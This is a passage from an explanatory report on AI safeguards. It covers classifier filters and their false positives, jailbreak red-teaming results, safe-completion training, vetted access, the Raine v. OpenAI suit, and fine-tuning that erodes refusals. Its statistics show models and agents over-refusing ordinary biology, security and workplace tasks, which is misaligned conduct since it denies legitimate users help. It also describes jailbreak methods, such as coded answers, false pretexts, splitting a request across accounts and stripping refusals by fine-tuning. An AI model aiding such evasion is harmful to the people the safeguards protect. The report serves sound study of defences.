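UK AISI attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into building, testing and deploying defences. The two developers whose models held up in FAR.AI's tests had each worked on layered safeguards for about a year. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed in July with several layers of safeguards for ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI's testers worked with both companies to find and fix vulnerabilities.

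FAR.AI's results for plain requests give some further evidence that filters help. In biology, filters blocked at least 80 per cent of plain requests to each of the four models before the model could answer. Biology was also the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the models. In the other four domains, Gemini's filters blocked less than 3 per cent of plain requests, and random search broke its safeguards in every domain.

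Filters on requests can't be the whole explanation, because Sol's filter blocked less than 3 per cent of plain chemical requests, yet none of the 1,500 combinations was universal against Sol in chemistry. Sol's refusal training or its checks on answers must have stopped these attacks. FAR.AI recommends combining several independent layers for this reason.

Developers have concentrated this work on biology partly because the harm could be so great. UK AISI suggests that domains with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend, because strict filters there hinder fewer legitimate users. Cybersecurity is harder in this respect because so much security work is dual use.

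## What do stronger filters cost harmless users?

Filters that make safeguards harder to bypass also block people with harmless requests. Anthropic has published enough about its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, to show this trade-off in some detail.

### From written rules to a filter

The constitution in a constitutional classifier is a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The list has to describe harmless content as well as harmful content, or the classifier tends to flag too much.

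*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic turns the list into a filter. A language model without refusal training writes questions on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and rephrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add harmless questions from contractors and train an input classifier and an output classifier on the whole collection. After each word or part of a word that the protected model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

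The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on a public collection of longer chats by at most half a percentage point. The developer's tolerance for false positives therefore determined how many attacks the system would catch.

Anthropic tested its classifiers with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, as it amounted to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

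An earlier prototype had been far stricter. In a bug bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on claude.ai, which would have made the service close to useless. Better training reduced the refusal rate to 1.74 per cent under the same rules. The improved version also let through fewer of the participants' existing attacks, although this comparison favours it because nobody had designed those attacks to beat it. When Anthropic opened a classifier-protected model to the public for a week in February 2025, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak.

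### Checking the answer together with the question

The first classifiers checked questions and answers separately, which attackers found ways to exploit. For instance, if the model answered in code words, the answer could look harmless to a classifier that had no access to the question. Such tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and another reduced it to 32 per cent.

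Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of an answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was harder to circumvent but took 50 per cent more compute. They then added a lighter classifier in front of it, so that the exchange classifier only had to check suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first classifier is an activation probe, which sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic on for a second check. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag leads only to that second check.

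| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, retested | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

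Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1 per cent to computation and refuses 0.05 per cent of requests, which it describes as an 87 per cent drop from the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. Compared with the retested first generation, the drop is just under a third, and the two intermediate versions refused slightly less. The reduction in computation is more impressive than the drop in refusals.

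Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability is not much to base a rate on. If the final version were as weak as the first generation, red-teamers would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The bounty also didn't attract every capable attacker. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

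### One threshold for everyone

A filter applies the same blocking threshold to a chemistry student and a would-be poisoner. If the developer lowers it, the filter catches more attacks but also blocks more homework questions.

Because malicious requests are rare, even a very accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 million requests, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 malicious ones and flag about 50,000 harmless ones, or about 50 harmless requests for each malicious one caught.

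To work out what a different threshold would do, suppose also that the scores of harmless and malicious requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The 95 per cent and 0.05 per cent figures then put the centres of the curves about 4.9 standard deviations apart, and the other rows of the table are calculated from that distance.

| Malicious requests caught, of 1,000 | Harmless requests flagged, of 100 million | Share of flags that are correct |
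|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2,120 | 27% |
| 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 990 | 454,000 | 0.2% |
| 999 | 3,250,000 | 0.03% |

Blocking 990 malicious requests instead of 950 also blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each extra malicious request. Whether this is worth it depends on the harm being prevented. It would be clearly unreasonable for rude limericks but may be reasonable for biological weapons.

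A better classifier moves the two curves further apart, so the developer can reduce both kinds of error at once. This is how Anthropic got from 44 to 1.74 per cent without changing the rules. Attackers move the curves closer together by rewording their requests until they score like harmless ones. The developer can respond by lowering the threshold, but then people who never tried to bypass anything get more refusals.

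Stronger filters don't affect all harmless users equally. If every false positive in the example fell on the 1 per cent of requests that concern chemistry, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent would mean that 5 per cent of those requests were wrongly blocked. Real filters are also uneven, though less so. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

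### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block many requests that it expected to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed, so fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because one that gets a request slightly past the boundary may unlock only something in the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

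In cybersecurity, Anthropic meant to block penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's systems with permission. It also blocked much low-risk dual-use work, a category that includes scanning publicly accessible systems and looking for flaws that other tools can already find. It did not intend to block debugging or log analysis, but expected the margin to catch some of these requests too. In biology, it blocked almost all requests.

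In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that flagged requests to Fable 5 through the programming interface were refused outright unless the developer had switched on the fallback. It adds that Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its general test of ability.

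The 5 per cent includes requests that Anthropic had good reason to block, so it is not a false positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent for Constitutional Classifiers, which counts requests rather than sessions. But the gap is so large that the breadth of the rules probably explains much of it, since the earlier system covered only weapons-related content. If the rules cover nearly all of biology, a classifier can apply them perfectly and still block many harmless users.

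SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner who found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often than Anthropic's figure of 5 per cent. Terms such as CVE, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, frequently set them off. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's figure averages over many people who never ask about security.

At the end of June, after a reported bypass led to a dispute with the US government, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

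Some of Fable 5's safeguards were at first invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported that, after criticism, Anthropic decided to make the safeguards for work on frontier language models visible, and a spokesperson admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden safeguard is worse for harmless users than a visible one because users who don't know about it have no reason to rephrase the question or try another tool.

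The biology filter became much narrower in August. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 can now help many more people who want to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

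So most of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by the new rules. Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research but gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made attacks easier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also hands over flagged cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 did.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

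Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, whether it comes from a filter or from the model's own training. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six current models in August 2026 on thousands of prompts from public test sets. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of prompts on XSTest, an older set of safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, and 15.2 to 45.2 per cent on FalseReject. The table gives the refusals that the models themselves wrote on OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set.

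| Model | Harmless requests refused by the model |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% |

Opus 5 has the lowest over-refusal rate in the table, but Anthropic's classifier blocked a further 17.4 per cent of the requests, bringing the total to 23.6 per cent. Someone who tested only the model's own replies would miss the classifier's blocks, nearly three-quarters of that total, and conclude that the model rarely over-refuses.

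These sets consist of prompts that tend to provoke refusals, so an ordinary user will be refused far less often. The results are better for comparing systems than for estimating how often people are refused in everyday use.

Jordan also found that many refusals depend more on the kind of output requested than on the topic. Jordan took 265 requests that the models had sometimes refused, all for something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same subject. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests. An explanation will be enough for a student, but not for someone who needs the code.

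Agents can be overcautious too. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether they proceed or hold back before taking an action at work. They held back in 28.1 per cent of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0 per cent of the cases where they should have held back. The two kinds of case were almost equally common, so the mix of cases doesn't explain the imbalance.

### What researchers and defenders lose

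Biologists have some of the strongest evidence for their complaint. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. The harmless version concerns an ordinary human protein, the dual-use version concerns a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism, and an intermediate version concerns other serious pathogens. The table shows how often six of the 19 models refused the harmless and dual-use versions in May 2026.

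| Model | Harmless version refused | Dual-use version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Kimi refused nearly everything, so its refusals are almost useless for judging risk. Grok best separated the harmless version from the dual-use one. Opus 4.7 refused the harmless version more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused the dual-use version 100 per cent of the time.

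The stricter Opus 4.7 may still withstand jailbreaks better, which is one of the main reasons for having a safety margin. The test can't show whether it does, because all the prompts were plain. Grok's good result has the same limitation, and FAR.AI's expert attacks did break the biology safeguards of another version, Grok 4.3. The dual-use prompts also described legitimate research, so refusing all of them isn't clearly the right answer. Weidener and colleagues work for a company that develops AI for science, and would benefit from fewer refusals.

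A refusal does more damage in an automated research pipeline than in a chat, because it can stop the whole process. If a pipeline has ten steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrongly refused, it will finish without a mistaken refusal only about 60 per cent of the time.

Security specialists make a similar complaint. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2 per cent of them. The rate was 34.3 per cent for malware analysis and 43.8 per cent for system hardening, which means fixing weak points before an attacker can use them. The models did so 2.7 times as often when prompts contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". The three models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe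 current products, but the problem persists. According to SC Media, specialists including the head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force reported that Fable 5 blocked harmless security work.

Campbell and colleagues argue that filters mainly burden defenders. An attacker can switch to a model without safeguards or use a jailbreak, while a company's security team has to work with the products the company has approved, often in a hurry. If so, a filter could leave a company less secure even if it never helps an attacker.

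Anthropic accepts that its filters frustrate legitimate users, but says that much of their work is dual use. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and someone who wanted a poison could describe their project in much the same way. The company also argues that the realistic alternative to a wide filter was to wait weeks or months for a more precise biology classifier, which would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology.

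The defenders' argument is strongest where attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere. Anthropic largely concedes this, since it sees a benefit in Fable 5 finding flaws that many widely available models could also find. But the safety margin blocked much of this work. The argument is weaker for abilities that no other available model has.

The fallback to a weaker model reduces the burden on defenders but doesn't remove it. The weaker model may answer a question about a blood test almost as well, but someone designing a protein or searching for a subtle flaw in a large program may have chosen Fable 5 for the capabilities the weaker model lacks. Anthropic offers these users vetted access, and it expects to keep blocking high-risk security work for everyone else until it can better restrict that work to people it has reason to trust.

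## Can a safeguard tell a malicious user from a harmless one?

If safeguards could tell malicious users from harmless ones, developers could block fewer harmless people without helping attackers. But the request alone is often not enough to tell them apart. Suppose someone asks how ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, spreads through a hospital's network. The same words could come from the hospital's head of security trying to close off the routes, a student revising for an exam, a novelist planning a chapter or a criminal planning an attack.

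They don't all need the same answer, though. The student and the novelist would probably be happy with an overview, while the head of security and the criminal want details. A safeguard that limits detail can therefore serve the student and the novelist without giving the criminal much, but it fails the head of security.

### What the request can settle

Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request show how much a classifier can tell about a user's intent from the content of a request alone. The table shows how each category is meant to be handled for Claude Fable 5.

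| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, tampering with logs, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from one compromised machine to the next | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
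| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

In the top and bottom rows, the content of a request is enough to decide how to handle it. Anthropic prohibits activities that offer attackers far more than defenders, are overtly criminal or contribute to very serious harm. Some people who ask for help with these activities are harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use a few of the prohibited techniques, such as ways of avoiding detection, but blocks them whatever the user's purpose because the potential harm is so great.

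Content can also show what kind of work someone is doing. Anthropic's rules allow a user to take malware apart to see how it works, but not to improve or debug it. A classifier can apply that distinction without knowing anything about the user.

High-risk dual use is much harder to judge because a penetration tester's job is to imitate an intruder, so both may take identical steps. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A user can claim to have a client's permission, or even paste in a contract, but the classifier can't check with the client.

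Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, while allowing it to find those that they can. As competitors improve, the same request from the same user could move from high-risk to low-risk dual use.

### Guessing intent from the conversation

The rest of a conversation sometimes helps a safeguard tell whether a user is malicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI policy for users who clearly say they intend to do harm, for example that they want to blow up a building. Under this policy, the model should politely refuse such a user, even if it would give the same general information to anyone else.

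Signs of good intent are much less useful because attackers can fake them. Yuan and colleagues note that jailbreaks on dual-use topics often start with a pretext, such as coursework or security research, then push the model from general discussion towards specifics.

A claim about purpose is reassuring only if honest users are more likely than attackers to make it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people who ask for an exploit are malicious. Attackers know that a claim of authorisation may help, so 90 of them make one. Only 270 of the 900 honest users do. A quarter of the people who claim authorisation are then malicious, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of those who don't. A model that trusted the claim would favour the group with the higher proportion of attackers.

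Honest users leave out context for many reasons. They may be in a hurry, be unable to name a client, or not realize that an explanation is needed. Someone who has just discovered an intruder in a company's network may paste in a suspicious command and ask only what it does.

Inferring a user's situation or intent from the conversation works better for accidental misuse, since most people in distress have no reason to mislead the system and their earlier messages can show that they are at risk. For deliberate circumvention, it mainly catches people who carelessly reveal what they want.

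### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. This approach focuses on whether the answer would be harmful, which reduces the need to guess what the user intends. Under the older refusal training, models learned to either answer a request fully or refuse it, depending on how harmful the user's intent seemed.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when given the request that o3 had answered. It instead referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draw up a checklist of questions for suppliers.

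The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, it generates its own answers, and a scoring system rates each from 0 to 1 for safety, s, and helpfulness, h. The model's reward is the product of the two:

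reward = h × s.

To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a user asks for something dangerous. A full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores only 0.1 for helpfulness, so it earns 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows. Useful alternatives also count as help, so the model can earn a reward even when it can't do what the user asked.

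OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The policy on wrongdoing used to be based on whether a request sought advice or instructions, but is now based on whether the answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of well-known car-theft tactics.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. They trained and compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and they also compared GPT-5 with o3. Another AI model graded the answers and sorted the prompts by apparent intent.

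| Prompts | Safety, controlled comparison | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled comparison | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Better |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain | 9 points better |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4 | 10 points better |

The controlled comparison is the better test of the method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. It supports the claim that safe completions help with dual-use requests. But the change in training alone made little difference on malicious prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that safe completions caused GPT-5's ten-point improvement there. On malicious prompts about illicit activities, the version with safe completions was slightly less safe, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

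The scoring scale explains much of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers only safety education or general advice scores 2, so a model can gain a whole point without helping anyone do harm.

When GPT-5 gave unsafe answers, they were less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. In the controlled comparison on these prompts, safe completions made the answers more helpful and left them about as safe.

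Human reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 prompts without consulting OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 per cent of the answers produced with safe-completion training as safe, compared with 87 per cent of those produced with refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30 per cent.

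OpenAI tested its own method on prompts from its own users, without attackers who adapted to each answer. The results are good evidence about ambiguous requests but weak evidence about determined attackers. Judging by Jordan's tests, other developers' models also seem to decide what to allow based on the type of output.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) accepts the criticism that refusal training can be shallow and brittle, but its method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing. It aims to make refusals more informative and constructive.

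### Harmless questions in a harmful project

A burglar might ask when a street is quietest, how a common type of lock works and which jewellery keeps its value. Each question is ordinary. OpenAI's scoring rates one answer at a time, so it could rate each answer safe even though the harm comes from combining them.

Suppose a harmful project requires answers to five such questions, and 1 per cent of a service's 100 million honest users ask each one in a given month. If ten attackers also ask them, blocking any one question would turn away 100,000 honest users for every attacker. No threshold for judging single requests solves this, because the attackers ask the same questions as everyone else.

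If honest users' interests were unrelated, only one in 10 billion would ask all five questions. Real interests cluster, so a locksmith who writes crime novels might well ask everything the burglar does. Even so, seeing all five questions together would give a much better basis for suspicion than seeing only one.

An attacker can keep a safeguard from connecting related questions by spreading them over separate conversations, accounts or companies. A developer can reconnect some of the questions by reviewing accounts over time, but it can't see what a user asks a competitor.

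Splitting a project also requires some expertise, because the attacker has to know which pieces are necessary, recognise wrong answers and put the results together. A novice who needs the whole plan from the model has to ask for it, and that request is much easier to recognise as harmful. Splitting therefore weakens safeguards most against people who already know a good deal about the subject.

### Checking who the user is

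None of these approaches helps the hospital's head of security, who needs the same details as the criminal. Vetted access uses evidence from outside the conversation to tell the two apart. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. OpenAI has published more detailed rules for its programme, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak.

OpenAI says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, their security experience and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

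Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking fixes, while Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments. Blue members get fewer refusals from some older and smaller models, but GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, keeps its standard safeguards for them. Only Red members can reduce Astra's refusals. An administrator must enable the extra access, and in OpenAI's coding app it stays off until the user switches it on. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, because vetted users keep the ordinary protections during everyday work.

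Members give up some privacy in return. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Daybreak membership doesn't automatically include zero data retention, OpenAI's arrangement for not storing a customer's data. This can be a problem for a security firm that handles clients' confidential code.

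Vetting tends to favour organisations that already have security teams and paperwork, though small ones may need the help more. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions, and applicants must be at least 18. A talented freelance researcher may therefore get less help than a mediocre employee of an approved company. The clinic administrator who wants to check her software could apply for Blue, but approval isn't automatic, and buying a larger subscription wouldn't guarantee it.

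Vetting is also better at establishing who users are than what they are doing on a particular day. OpenAI's rules forbid members to test systems without permission, but make them responsible for staying within their authorisation. A dishonest employee can have a valid passport and a real job. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. The checks do make misuse riskier for users, because their accounts are no longer anonymous.

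Some ways of sorting users, such as by nationality, are very poor guides to whether someone is an attacker. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The restriction therefore also cut off American defenders.

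Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there had been any serious misuse to prevent. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the flaws it revealed were few, minor and already known, and that they had been found using a capability defenders rely on every day.

### Raine v. OpenAI

If OpenAI's account is correct, Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing the company over his death, was both a vulnerable user and someone who deliberately got around safeguards.

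The family says that ChatGPT gave Adam harmful information about suicide. In their complaint, they argue that a trusted person might have responded with concern and encouraged him to get professional help, but ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also blame OpenAI's design choices, alleging that the company blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

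OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). The company also argued that he broke its terms of use, intentionally worked around its safety filters and repeatedly disguised his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

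Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

The full conversations would help to settle what happened. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected passages that needed more context, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

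If Adam did hide his intentions to get answers that ChatGPT would otherwise have withheld, he deliberately circumvented its safeguards, but he was still just as vulnerable. A security tester would record a successful bypass, but a person who knew about his distress might have taken the concealment as a reason for more concern.

The 100 referrals could support either side. They suggest that ChatGPT often responded to signs of danger, as OpenAI argues. But if it had detected so many warning signs, a harmless-sounding explanation he gave later deserved less trust than the same explanation from a stranger.

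If the safeguard had withheld dangerous details whatever reason the user gave, it would not have mattered whether Adam's reason was true. Novelists and researchers would also have been refused, which seems a small loss when the details could help someone end their life. This would still not have addressed the family's wider complaint that the conversations themselves made Adam's despair worse.

The courts have not settled who is responsible. The coordination order, *Order Re* (2026), lists the Raines' case among those in the combined California proceeding. The San Francisco court will consider shared questions about whether GPT-4o, the model involved, was a defective product, according to *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman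 appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

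## What happens to safeguards when users retrain the model?

Some customers can change a model themselves through fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own examples. A school might fine-tune a general chatbot on a few hundred good tutoring conversations so that it explains algebra the way the teachers want. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute answers, to make the example answers more likely. In symbols, it looks for the weights that maximise

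log p(answer 1 | prompt 1) + log p(answer 2 | prompt 2) + …,

where p is the probability of an answer given its prompt.

If a school retrains a model as an algebra tutor using examples that contain no refusals, nothing in the training rewards refusing harmful requests. The tutor may then refuse them less often, and the school may not notice because it tests the tutor on algebra. A jailbreak works only for the people who use it, but the retrained tutor may give a harmful answer to any pupil who asks for one plainly. An attacker can use the same kind of training to remove refusals on purpose.

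### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmless data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) retrained two models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions before and after. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

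Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which was the study's threshold for weakened refusal.

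The researchers retrained most versions with LoRA, a common method that takes little compute. It trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table covers seven of the models, each trained three times on 1,600 examples from each collection.

| Training data | Versions with weakened refusal, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 |
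| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 |

How much retraining weakens a model's safeguards depends partly on the kind of data. Broad collections that teach a model to follow instructions caused most of the damage, while narrow tasks with a fixed kind of answer caused little. But this isn't a reliable rule, because the mathematics problems weakened the safeguards of all three versions of OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Chance also matters, since repeating the training with the same model and data but a different random starting point changed harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

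The test has two limits. The researchers cut off each answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the results show whether a model started to comply, but not whether its help was useful. The requests were also openly harmful, so the results don't show whether a fine-tuned model treats a distressed user worse.

Fewer examples can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca examples. They measured its unsafe answers to harmful requests and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

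| Training | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The last row is more worrying than the 75.4 per cent result, although that figure is the most striking. The model in the last row lost only about three points of general knowledge, so it would have seemed fine in everyday use, yet it gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the harmful requests. With the 75.4 per cent result, a customer would probably notice that the model had also become much worse at ordinary questions, and start again with gentler settings.

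Extra safety training before fine-tuning did not prevent the loss of safeguards. Guo and colleagues trained one version of the model on 10,000 additional examples of refusals, which reduced its rate of unsafe answers to zero. After they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless examples, the rate rose to 59.6 per cent.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report smaller effects in *Safety Offset Learning*, describing the damage from ordinary harmless data in their experiments as comparatively modest. All three of these 2026 studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

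### Why refusals are so easy to lose

A fine-tuned model might stop refusing because its activations no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Or the distinction might survive but have less effect on the answer. Cao and colleagues tested this with activation probes, which gave each request a harmfulness score. They fitted the probes to each original model and then applied them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. To measure how well a probe separated the two kinds of request, they used

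d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores,

where the standard deviation is pooled across the two groups. Dividing the d′ of the fine-tuned model by that of the original gives the share of the separation that remains.

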